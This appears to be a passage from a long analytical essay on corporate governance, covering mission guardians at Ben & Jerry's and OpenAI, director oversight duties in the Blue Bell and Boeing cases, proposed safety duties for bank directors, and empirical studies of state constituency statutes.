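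A few companies raise money from investors but let certain people put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns and choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three companies where such people could come into sharp conflict with investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics usually predict that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money, its founders may be hard to replace, and employees who own shares want the price to rise. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much. A chief executive who makes a terrible decision may be fired and lose a fortune in shares. But investors cannot remove a fully insulated guardian, and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting society because the benefit cannot be measured precisely. Guardians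 are "agents without principals", with little to stop them from acting rashly.

Harm to investors alone would not show that an arrangement had failed, because investors accepted that the mission might cost them money. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" only for cases where guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They say this has happened twice, first at Ben & Jerry's and then at OpenAI, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

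### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. Under the deal, Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, while an eleven-seat board took responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

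For two decades the board kept its disputes with Unilever private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that the closure would have devastated the local economy.

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a license since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories around 2014. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that such sales were "inconsistent with our values" and that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors disowned the statement with that promise and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.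 Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Fried and Reiter reason that Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel.

Unilever suffered most of the consequences. More than thirty American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into underperforming companies and pressing for change, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined its board in July 2022. The chief executive announced his retirement two months later.

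In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. The directors had tried to end the sales by letting his license lapse, but he ended up owning the business.

They sued Unilever the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, so the directors did win something for people they wanted to help. A second lawsuit followed in 2024, partly over whether Unilever had kept those promises. By the end of 2025 Unilever had spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit that made the board's chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and early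 in 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

### How much two failures can show

Fried and Reiter draw on three companies, and at one of them, Anthropic, a large enough majority of investors can remove the guardians. Their theory therefore rests on two failures, one of which came after the arrangement had held for twenty years. They leave out companies such as Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the controlling body's mission fits well with profit. That makes sense if the subject is conflict, but the remaining cases are the ones most likely to go wrong. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely.

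Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. The main events are public record, so his involvement matters more for contested judgments, such as the claim that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which had centered on matters such as sustainability and farming. The company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan", which supports the claim, but they also describe an aim of eliminating injustice in "international communities", which the directors could rely on.

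The cost of the boycott is also hard to estimate. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and news coverage linked the fall in its shares to rising commodity prices. Its chief executive left after both the quarrel over ice cream and a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

The outcome in Israel may have resulted as much from divided power as from unaccountable guardians. The directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever could undo it by transferring the business to Zinger. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Guardians with full control of the product could have stopped the sales, though they would still have been free to harm investors.

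Excessive caution may also be justified where the danger is catastrophic. The project with a 1% chance of disaster has an expected cost to society of 80.2. If a guardian blocked it and also wrongly blocked four safe projects that would each have earned 20, society would still be no worse off. This assumes that no other firm goes ahead with the dangerous project. Fried and Reiter expect that rivals without guardians would do so, which means that one or two guarded firms in an industry would achieve little. They take no position on whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

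### What should happen if the skeptics are right

If a law doesn't change pay or board elections, skeptics predict no measurable change in accidents, pollution or any other harm to outsiders. They expect a constituency statute to matter mainly by making it easier for a board to resist a takeover. Managers would then keep their jobs longer after poor results, pay higher wages and earn less for shareholders.

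Some effects of shielding managers would look like caution. Managers who want a quiet life avoid bold projects, and lenders may welcome that. Gao and colleagues found that loan margins fell after states passed constituency statutes, which could mean that boards had become more careful on behalf of others or that managers had become more comfortable. Spending on disaster prevention better distinguishes these explanations, because a comfortable manager has no particular reason to increase it.

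Skeptics also expect that if managers choose the measures used to judge them, companies will publish more about stakeholders without treating them any better, and outsiders will find it harder to recognize a failure. Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that legislatures will then regulate less because boards appear to be handling the problem. This is the hardest of their predictions to check, because it concerns laws that legislatures would otherwise have passed.

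For companies with guardians, the theory predicts long periods in which nothing visible happens, followed by an occasional public rupture that harms both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter also expect few companies to choose fully insulated guardians again.

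## The case for a narrow duty about safety

Advocates of a narrow duty agree with the skeptics that directors will do little for people whom the law merely allows them to consider. They still think the law can make boards more careful if it names a particular danger, ensures that directors hear about it, and gives them both the power to stop the activity and a personal reason to use that power. A director who must keep one risk within a limit has fewer excuses than one who must balance everyone's interests.

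The most detailed proposals concern banks. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argue that directors and executives of financial firms whose failure could damage the whole economy should be personally liable for carelessness about risk. They say they are much more confident about the problem than about their solution.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

The business judgment rule rests partly on the idea that investors who own a little of many companies can absorb the failure of one, and so want managers to take risks. Armour and Gordon point out that this assumes one company's failure does little damage to the others. When a large bank fails, borrowers lose their source of credit and share prices fall across the market, so owning many different shares doesn't protect investors.

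Their example is a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. A manager owns half of them, and outside investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other firms. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning the bank $333,000 and a 10% chance of wiping it out, which would also cut the value of the shares in the other firms by 10%.

Manager: ½ × (0.9 × $333,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000) ≈ +$100,000

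Outside investors: +$100,000 − 0.1 × 10% × $100,000,000 = −$900,000

The bank's share price would still rise. An investor who sold the bank's shares in protest would give up the expected gain of $100,000 and still face the expected loss of $1 million on everything else. The share price therefore does not reflect that loss, and a manager paid to raise it acts against the interests of even most of the bank's own shareholders. With these numbers, the outside investors lose whenever the bank's failure would reduce the value of their other shares by more than 1%.

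If this is right, shareholders and the public want the same thing from a large bank, and a duty to shareholders could protect both. The argument is weaker for other kinds of disaster. The debt-free firm's project described earlier has a 1% chance of causing 9,900 of uncompensated harm. If a fraction *s* of that harm reaches the firm's own shareholders through their other investments, the project is worth 18.8 − 99*s* to them, so they would oppose it only if *s* were above about 0.19. A banking crisis might push *s* above that level, because much of its damage is lost business. A chemical leak that killed thousands of people in one town would not, since share prices don't reflect most of what those people lost.

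Armour and Gordon also treat banks as a special case. They conclude that ordinary lawsuits deter risk much more effectively for a nuclear plant or a deep-sea oil well, because the victims suffer direct physical harm and the firm is usually still solvent when it happens. Governments can also threaten to withdraw a license. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP recognized charges of $42.7 billion. When a bank fails, by contrast, courts generally don't compensate purely financial losses spread across the economy, and governments tend to rescue the bank rather than punish it. Armour and Gordon do not trust regulators to fill the gap alone, because a firm that aims only to raise its share price will often find lobbying cheaper than becoming safer.

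### Two proposals for banks

Armour and Gordon would change the law in two ways. First, executives whose pay depends on the share price would have to disclose large risks to an independent board committee, because their pay gives them a conflict of interest. If they did not, or if the committee's review was a sham, they would have to hand back their gains from the risky strategy. Second, directors would have to oversee how much risk the bank takes, whether or not any regulation covers it, and would be liable for negligence. A court would ask how much care diversified shareholders would have wanted, and following usual industry practice would not be a complete defense.

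The idea has precedents in banking. In *Hun v. Cary* (1880), New York's highest court held the directors of a savings bank liable for negligence, reasoning that a bank could be "wrecked by a breath of suspicion". Another New York court said in 1940 that bank directors must meet a stricter standard than other directors. Such liability faded after the federal government began insuring deposits in 1933, and many states later let all kinds of companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

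Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, would have managers consider the public directly. *Corporate Risk-Taking and Public Duty* (Schwarcz 2015) criticizes the financial rules adopted after the 2008 crisis for assuming that investors would oppose excessive risk. In *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest* (2016), he calls a risk excessive for a person if that person's expected costs exceed their expected benefits. By this definition, the project with a 1% chance of disaster is excessive for society but not for the investors. He would therefore place a "public governance duty" on managers of systemically important firms, meaning those whose collapse would spread through the economy.

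Schwarcz argues in *Controlling Systemic Risk Through Corporate Governance* (2017) that the usual objection to any duty toward the public, that companies do more good than harm by pursuing profit, does not hold for systemic harm. His full article, *Corporate Risk Taking and Public Duty*, contains a model law with sections on liability, enforcement, defenses, insurance, and whistleblowers' rights and obligations.

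Schwarcz's proposed duty covers people who own no shares, while Armour and Gordon's protects them only when shareholders would suffer too. But Schwarcz's duty requires managers to estimate the public's losses, and it needs a new system of enforcement. Under Armour and Gordon's proposal, directors would owe their duty to the company, so shareholders could sue in the courts that already hear such cases.

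### Delaware's oversight duty

Delaware already has a limited duty of this kind. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for monitoring and reporting. Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore what it reports. Because the courts treat either failure as bad faith, and so as disloyalty, a company's charter cannot excuse it.

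Most of these claims fail early. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must normally first ask the board to bring the case. To skip that step, the shareholder must show before trial, with specific facts, that most directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

One claim that did succeed at this stage concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in early 2015. Three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers, and had to accept new investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders. According to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's judgment in the case, managers knew of five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten more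 in 2014. The board's 2014 minutes mentioned sanitation only once, to note that an outside audit had gone well.

The judgment, written by the state's chief justice, listed three things that Blue Bell's board appeared to lack: a committee in charge of food safety, time set aside for the subject at regular meetings of the full board, and a requirement that managers send the board their safety reports. The lower court had dismissed the claim as a complaint about how well the monitoring worked. The Supreme Court disagreed, because managers' compliance with food regulations did not mean that the *board* was monitoring anything. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a law firm's note to its clients, concluded that the decision was not a "sea change", but that it stressed the duty to monitor whatever a company's survival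 depends on.

Two years later, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found the same three gaps that Strine had listed at Blue Bell, this time for airplane safety. Managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board. She also let the shareholders pursue the claim that the directors had ignored a red flag, because they had treated the first crash as a public relations problem rather than a question about the airplane.

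Both cases were decided without a trial, at a stage when the judges had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. They are therefore a firmer guide to what a board must not fail to do than to what these directors did.

### Boeing after the settlement

In November 2021, Boeing's directors settled a lawsuit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf, so the $237.5 million, which insurers paid, went to Boeing. Boeing also promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and to have different people serve as chief executive and chair. In 2019, after the second crash, it had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and a new safety organization that reported to that committee and to the chief engineer. The families of the dead received compensation through separate agreements with the Justice Department.

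On paper, the new arrangements fixed everything the court had found missing. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. But on January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back. Nobody on duty had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work.

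The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety, grounded 171 planes and then identified 97 alleged violations of its rules at Boeing and its main supplier. Federal accident investigators concluded in June 2025 that the blowout reflected "systemic nonconformance issues". The Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached its 2021 agreement over the crashes, but a federal judge rejected the resulting guilty plea, partly because it was unclear what the breach had been. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the crash victims' families.

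Shareholders sued again, and the case went back to the same judge, who dismissed it in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). This time the shareholders had ninety-five pages of warnings from the board's own papers, covering inexperienced workers, defective parts, tools left in aircraft and poor records. Zurn held that these were at most yellow flags, because many concerned business risks rather than breaches of the law, managers were working on the problems, and several were unrelated to the door plug. She reasoned that treating every report to a board as a red flag would make the most diligent boards the easiest to sue.

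The details are somewhat troubling even if the legal reasoning is sound. In 2023 the board's audit committee learned that workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps at a steady rate since 2021, and that efforts to stop it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The committee also heard that the FAA had sent notices about compliance. The shareholders could not show that directors knew some of those notices concerned missing records of removed parts, one of the failures behind the blowout. The directors had far more information than in 2018, but the most useful part may have been too general to act on.

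Boeing's directors also had the power to slow production, and Zurn treated the production schedule as a business decision for the board. Shareholders complained of a misplaced focus on rapid production in both cases, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Boeing delayed some planned increases, but the fixed limit came from the FAA, which capped 737 MAX output at 38 planes a month after the blowout.

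### Objections to a safety duty

Courts act only after something has gone wrong. Armour and Gordon reply that liability works by deterrence, and they would let shareholders sue over any loss large enough to threaten a bank's stability, whether or not the bank fails. Their example is the London Whale affair, in which JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on a trader's bets. Directors could be liable for such a loss if poor oversight contributed to it. This works where serious but survivable losses come before catastrophic ones. It does little to prevent a catastrophe that comes without earlier losses, or to help victims when the catastrophe also destroys the firm.

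A second objection is that the oversight duty covers a board's procedures but not its judgment. This is true of current Delaware law, as the second Boeing case clearly shows, and it is deliberate. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen its losses on mortgages, and warned that judges can almost never tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a business risk correctly. Armour and Gordon think the court missed an opportunity. They think hindsight is less of a problem when a whole industry takes too much risk, because what seemed reasonable at the time is then a poor guide. That may hold for a bank, because a court can compare its capital and short-term borrowing with its losses. A court would find it harder to decide how many hours of training a factory should have given its workers.

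A company can try to settle priorities in its charter, as OpenAI has done by having its directors consider only its mission on safety questions. But someone still has to decide how much risk is too much and act if the directors get it wrong.

Personal liability may also drive away good directors. Allen, the judge who wrote *Caremark*, warned in another case that even a small chance of paying for a company's losses could make a board avoid risky projects altogether. Armour and Gordon would therefore base damages on what a director has earned from the company, perhaps limited to a few years' pay. They would let companies cover directors' legal costs but not the full damages.

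A rough calculation shows how much liability capped at three years' pay might deter. The large companies whose pay Bebchuk and Tallarita examined gave outside directors about $319,000 a year, which makes the cap about $957,000. Suppose a director owns 0.1% of the shares and faces a 1% chance of a disaster for which she would certainly have to pay the full cap. Her expected payment is about $9,600, while she bears only a thousandth of what the company spends on prevention. Leaving aside the fall in her own shares, she would support any precaution that removed the danger for less than $9.6 million. That limit is far too low if the disaster would do $10 billion of harm, because prevention is then worth $100 million to society. If the harm would be $100 million, prevention is worth only $1 million, and she might support spending far too much. Fear of ruin or disgrace would make her willing to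 have the company spend more. Capped liability could thus make directors too cautious about moderate risks and still be too weak to deter catastrophic ones.

Who enforces the duty also matters. Schwarcz would create a duty that private shareholders have little reason to enforce, so enforcement would fall to public agencies or whistleblowers. Armour and Gordon distrust agencies and cite Britain, where bank executives already had a legal duty to take reasonable care. By 2014 regulators had pursued only one executive from the country's large failed or rescued banks, Peter Cummings of HBOS. They fined him about $750,000, though he had earned about $3.7 million in one year before the crisis.

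### Do safety and risk committees work?

The Boeing case alone is not enough to answer this question. The blowout happened more than four years after the board set up the safety committee, in a factory that had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, and nobody can observe how Boeing would have fared without the committee. The case does show that a well-run committee can meet often and hear about the right subjects while the factory it oversees still sends out a plane with bolts missing.

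Banks provide broader evidence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), whom Armour and Gordon cite, found that American banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. Armour and Gordon call this one of the few features of a bank associated with smaller losses. This is also only an association, since a cautious board might choose both a powerful risk manager and safer loans. The most convincing test would compare firms that the law required to create a committee with similar firms that had no such requirement.

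If advocates of a narrow duty are right, such committees should make the most difference where an outside rule defines the danger and directors face consequences for ignoring a warning, and little difference where a board only has to receive reports. Firms respond to liability in some areas, including pollution, but that evidence mostly concerns companies that must pay for the harm themselves, and few directors have ever paid for an oversight failure with their own money.

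## Did constituency statutes change how American firms take risks?

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its board, wherever the company does business. Two companies on the same street in Chicago can therefore have boards with different duties if one is incorporated in Illinois and the other in Delaware. Illinois adopted a constituency statute in 1985, which permits directors to weigh the interests of workers, lenders and towns, but Delaware has never adopted one.

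More than thirty states adopted constituency statutes at different dates. Economists treat this as a natural experiment because the laws divided similar firms into groups, much as a researcher might have done. They have compared the groups' loans, patents, taxes, accounts and hiring, which mostly reflect ordinary business risk rather than catastrophic risk. Economists can still use these comparisons to test whether a duty that no stakeholder can enforce changes what boards do.

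### A response to hostile takeovers

States passed constituency statutes from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, along with other laws to help boards resist hostile bids. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) describes this history. Some of the other laws confirmed that a company could use a poison pill, which makes a hostile bid far more expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. Business combination laws made a successful bidder wait before merging the company into its own, and fair price laws protected shareholders who had not sold at the first offer. Many constituency statutes covered all board decisions, including responses to a bid.

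Businesses did most of the lobbying for constituency statutes, and some of them were facing a takeover. Unions often supported them. A Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania called the proposal "big business legislation" but argued that it was also progressive because it would protect constituents who worked in those businesses' factories. New York's bill came with a memorandum about sparing employees and towns from disruption, and supporters in Nevada said directors could block a takeover that might close a plant. These arguments were about jobs and local economies rather than accidents. Only two of the statutes, in Arizona and Texas, mention the environment.

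Researchers disagree about how many states adopted constituency statutes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count 35 adoptions, as does *Do Constituency Statutes Deter Tax Avoidance?* (Wu and Ye, 2019), which dates them from 1984 to 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues count 33 states with a statute in force at some point between 2000 and 2019. They left out North Carolina and Virginia because they could not verify that either had one, which probably explains the difference. Louisiana dropped its statute at the start of 2015. Companies must opt in to the statute in Georgia, Maryland and Tennessee, and may opt out in Arizona. The other 29 states gave companies no such choice.

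The adoption dates are less certain than the number of states that adopted these statutes. Bebchuk and colleagues put Connecticut's adoption in 1988, while Gao and colleagues use 1997. Gao and colleagues found six states where legal researchers gave different dates from theirs. Their estimate hardly changed when they used the other dates or when they left out those six states.

### Cheaper loans and more patents

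Gao and colleagues' estimate implies that loan margins fell by about 13%, slightly less than the roughly 15% they reported. Their estimate is −0.142 in logarithms, and 1 − e^−0.142 is about 0.13. On their average margin of 1.91 percentage points, that is a fall of 0.25 points rather than 0.29, which would save about $1 million a year on the average loan of $395 million.

Margins fell more at companies whose lenders, workers, customers or suppliers had been poorly protected, such as companies whose assets would fetch little in a liquidation or companies in industries with few union members. They also fell more at companies closer to default. This pattern supports the view that wider duties make firms more cautious, because a promise to consider lenders matters most to a lender with no other protection.

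The companies' ratio of debt to assets rose by four percentage points. Even so, their estimated chance of default fell and their credit ratings improved, which suggests that their debt became safer, as supporters of wider duties would predict. Gao and colleagues also checked whether lenders were only responding to a lower risk of takeover, since a buyer often adds a lot of new debt to a company. They found no significant change in the companies' chance of being acquired.

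The size of the effect is a little hard to believe. Gao and colleagues compare it with research finding that clawbacks, rules that let a company take back executives' pay, cut loan margins by about 0.33 percentage points. Constituency statutes appear to have cut margins by about three quarters as much, even though clawbacks change what executives stand to lose and the statutes only give directors a permission that, for everyday decisions, they mostly already had.

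Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk (2016) used the statutes to study innovation and found that companies' patents rose by at least 6.4% and that citations per patent rose too. Research often fails and takes years to produce returns. They suggest that the statutes gave managers legal support to invest in it despite shareholder pressure for quicker returns. Because these companies experimented more, the result counts against both the prediction that managers with more freedom will choose a quiet life and the idea that wider duties make boards cautious about everything.

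Cheaper loans and more patents are compatible, because a company can refuse gambles that endanger its loans while taking many that do not. Suppose the invented company, with assets of 100 and debts of 80, spends 5 on a research project with a one-in-ten chance of earning 60. It ends up with 95 if the project fails and 155 if it succeeds. The lenders receive their 80 in either case, so only the shareholders bear the project's risk. Cheaper credit may also pay for some of the research, as Gao and colleagues point out.

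Patent counts, like loan margins, show little about how these companies treated dangers to outsiders, because a patent for a safer valve counts the same as one for a solvent that nobody has tested for toxicity.

### Who pays when companies avoid tax

Tax avoidance comes closer to an external harm, because when a company legally reduces its tax bill, the public pays more or receives less. If directors care about strangers at all, their companies should pay more tax once a statute protects directors from shareholders' lawsuits.

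Wu and Ye studied companies' taxes and found that the statutes did change risk-taking. The current tax rate, which is the tax due for the year as a share of profit, was 2.8 percentage points higher in the five years after a statute than in the five years before, against an average of 27.8%. But the total rate, which includes tax postponed to later years, did not change. The evidence on tax paid in cash was weak, partly because companies began reporting it only in 1987. Companies may have postponed less tax without paying more in the end.

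Mathers, Wang and Wang (2017), in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Tax Avoidance*, used the same statutes and concluded that companies avoided more tax after states adopted them. The effect was strongest among companies with limited financial resources.

The two studies agree on one point. In Wu and Ye's data, the rise in tax came from companies that were not short of money. It was concentrated among retailers, whose customers may punish a reputation for dodging taxes, and in states with high rates of organ donation and other signs of civic spirit. Directors may therefore give up some money for the public when the company can easily afford it and customers may notice. But the two studies found opposite average effects from the same laws, so neither average is reliable. This unreliability matters for catastrophic risk because the other studies mostly concern people who deal with the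 firm rather than the wider public.

### Slower bad news

Accountants call a company's reports conservative when they record losses promptly but gains only once they are reasonably certain. Conservative reports give lenders, workers and suppliers early warning of losses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues examined more than 124,000 annual observations of companies from 1979 to 2012 and found that reports became significantly less conservative after states adopted constituency statutes.

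They interpret the decline in conservative accounting as good news. In their view, workers and suppliers had wanted conservative accounts as a warning because they feared that directors would sacrifice their interests, and they no longer needed it once the board could protect them directly. The decline was larger where suppliers or customers had made specialized investments and where unemployment benefits were poor. After the statutes passed, companies also treated employees better, offered better products and kept suppliers longer.

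In *Cost of Conscious Capitalism*, Aswani, Bilokha and colleagues found a similar change but interpreted it in the opposite way. They studied 60,365 company-years from 1981 to 2010, using measures such as how far managers appeared to manipulate earnings, how readable the annual report was and how accurately analysts could forecast results. Companies became less open with investors after the statutes. Loss-making companies stayed hard to understand, while companies that needed to raise money from investors remained open. Aswani and colleagues argue that directors who must attend to more groups have less time to watch managers, which makes it easier for managers to hide poor results.

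The shielding explanation seems somewhat stronger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a larger fall in conservatism where managers owned more shares and committed institutional investors owned fewer. They take this to show that shareholders' demand for caution was not the cause, since shareholders in such companies demand less of it. But we would expect the same result if the statutes shielded managers, because outside owners are least able to monitor managers in these companies. And if the statutes had reassured everyone, it is unclear why the companies that needed investors' money were the ones that remained transparent.

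The motive hardly matters to people outside the company, because a company that reports bad news late leaves regulators and neighbors with less warning either way. But accounting losses are different from safety problems such as leaking valves, and neither study tested whether safety reports slowed as well.

If managers form alliances with their workers, as Pagano and Volpin predicted, hiring should also change. Chowdhury, Doukas and Park (2024), in *How Stakeholder Orientation Affects Labor Investment Efficiency*, measured how far each company's net hiring departed from the level its business justified, using 64,459 company-years from 1983 to 2018. After the statutes, companies hired fewer people than their business justified, especially where owners and boards were weak or a takeover was likely. Companies that had previously fired too many people did so less. Chowdhury, Doukas and Park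 see this as evidence of a bargain that protected managers and existing staff. Higher wages would have been more direct evidence, since companies can hire too few people for many other reasons.

Shareholders did not clearly lose from the statutes. Aswani and colleagues cite Cremers, Guernsey and Sepe (2019), who found that companies' market value rose relative to their assets after the statutes. Skeptics who expect managers to use wider duties mainly at shareholders' expense would have predicted a fall.

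### What directors bargained for

Bebchuk and colleagues looked for directors' motives in the contracts they signed, whereas all the studies above infer those motives from averages. The contracts came from 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million and covered by a constituency statute. Private equity firms buy companies to resell them at a profit, often cut jobs and may add debt, so a board that cared about workers or lenders had an obvious reason to ask for protections for them.

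The boards had time and leverage to bargain. The median negotiation lasted about 172 days, and in 78% of the deals the board won better terms than the buyer first offered. Shareholders received an average premium of 30% over the earlier share price. In the median deal, the company's top executives together made about $13 million on their shares and options and received about $8 million in severance and other payments tied to their jobs.

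Workers received very little. Only 3% of the 110 agreements limited the buyer's freedom to fire people. About two thirds promised to maintain the pay of employees whom the buyer kept, usually for a year. Buyers agreed to keep the headquarters where it was in 8% of deals and to continue local investment or charity in 4%. In 94% of deals, the contract expressly barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing its promises. None of the agreements protected suppliers, creditors or the environment. The only protection for customers was a promise to respect an existing privacy policy.

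One deal was subject to Connecticut's original statute, which required directors to consider stakeholders until the state replaced "shall" with "may" in 2010. Its terms were much like those of the other deals. A single sale is weak evidence, but this one gives no sign that requiring directors to consider stakeholders achieves more than permitting them to.

Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these sales with sales of Delaware companies. They argue that they did not need to, because a statute cannot have produced protections that the contracts do not contain. That is true of the contracts, but the statutes might also have led boards to refuse harmful offers, which would not appear among completed sales. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that a board worried about workers would more often demand protections than give up a profitable deal, so at least some contracts should contain them. Gao and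 colleagues found that the statutes did not change a company's chance of being acquired, which also makes it less likely that many boards were turning buyers away.

When a company is sold, many of its directors are about to leave and will not have to work with the employees or the town again. A board that runs a plant for another ten years has more reason to keep its workforce loyal and avoid complaints from its neighbors. The buyout evidence is therefore strong against the claim that directors will pay for other people's safety once they have nothing to gain, but weaker against the claim that the statutes improved everyday relations with employees and towns.

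The results for creditors are the hardest to reconcile. Banks charged less on the theory that boards would take less risk with their money, yet boards covered by the same kind of law obtained nothing for creditors when a buyer could add debt and make existing loans riskier. One explanation is that banks can write their own protection into a loan and don't need the board's, but then it is less clear why the board's wider duties would have made loans cheaper.

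### Other laws that states passed at the same time

Many states adopted constituency statutes while passing other takeover defenses, which makes the effects of the laws hard to separate. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that the effect of any one of these laws depends on the state's other takeover laws, the company's existing defenses, and court rulings. Some companies had lobbied for the laws, so for them the change did not come from outside. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these facts, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

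Gao and colleagues knew of this problem. Leaving out the loans of five companies that had lobbied for constituency statutes did not change their results. They also controlled for whether a state had a business combination law, a fair price law or a law limiting the votes of a bidder who buys a large stake, but they combined these into a single yes-or-no measure and left out laws about poison pills. *Shadow pills visible pill policy and firm value* (2026) explains why that omission may matter. A company can adopt a pill after a bidder appears, so a law that makes pills more secure strengthens the takeover defenses of every company in the state, even those that have never adopted one.

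The other laws could plausibly have produced the same results. Gao and colleagues cite Francis and others (2010), who found that companies in states with strong takeover laws paid about one percentage point less on new bonds than companies in states with weak ones, four times the effect that Gao and colleagues attribute to constituency statutes. *Playing It Safe* (2014) uses business combination laws to study managers' own aversion to risk, on the grounds that managers usually lose their jobs in hostile takeovers. If those laws changed how much risk managers took, a study of constituency statutes could easily attribute the change to the wrong law.

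The 5,000 trials with random adoption dates show that something happened to loan margins around the real dates, but they do not solve this problem. They cannot distinguish the effects of two laws passed in the same legislative session, because randomizing the shared date separates the companies from both laws at once.

### Too many tests on the same laws

Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose they test 20 outcomes that a law doesn't affect at all. The probability that at least one test will pass is

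1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which in this case lowers it from 5% to 0.25%.

In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Samadi and colleagues (2020) applied corrections of this kind to research on business combination laws and a federal trading experiment, and concluded that many published results were probably false positives. They did not examine constituency statutes, but researchers have tested the effects of those statutes on at least a dozen outcomes, including loan margins, patents, taxes, hiring and bank payouts. The true number is unknown because studies that find no effect often go unpublished.

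Gao and colleagues' main estimate is significant at the 5% level but, unlike several of their other estimates, not at the 1% level, so by the conventional calculation it would fail a correction for 20 tests. Their random-date trials, which measure luck differently, are more favorable, since none matched the real result. If those trials are a fair guide, luck is unlikely to explain the fall in margins, and the neighboring laws are the more serious doubt. Luck remains a possible explanation for the results of the studies on tax, openness and hiring.

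### When early adopters become the comparison

The dates of adoption create another problem, which Andrew Baker, David Larcker and Charles Wang have brought to the attention of finance researchers. When states adopt a law in different years, the usual method compares late adopters partly with early ones. Suppose that a statute lowers loan margins by 0.1 of a point each year after adoption. One state adopts it at the start of 1985 and another at the start of 1990. Between the end of 1989 and the end of 1991, margins fall by 0.2 in the late state. They also fall by 0.2 in the early state, where the law is still taking effect:

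(−0.2) − (−0.2) = 0

The comparison shows no effect even though the law works in both states. If the effect in the early state were wearing off, margins there would be rising, and the comparison would exaggerate the law's effect in the late state. Studies that pool all the adopting states average comparisons like these with better ones, so their estimates can be too small, too large or of the wrong sign.

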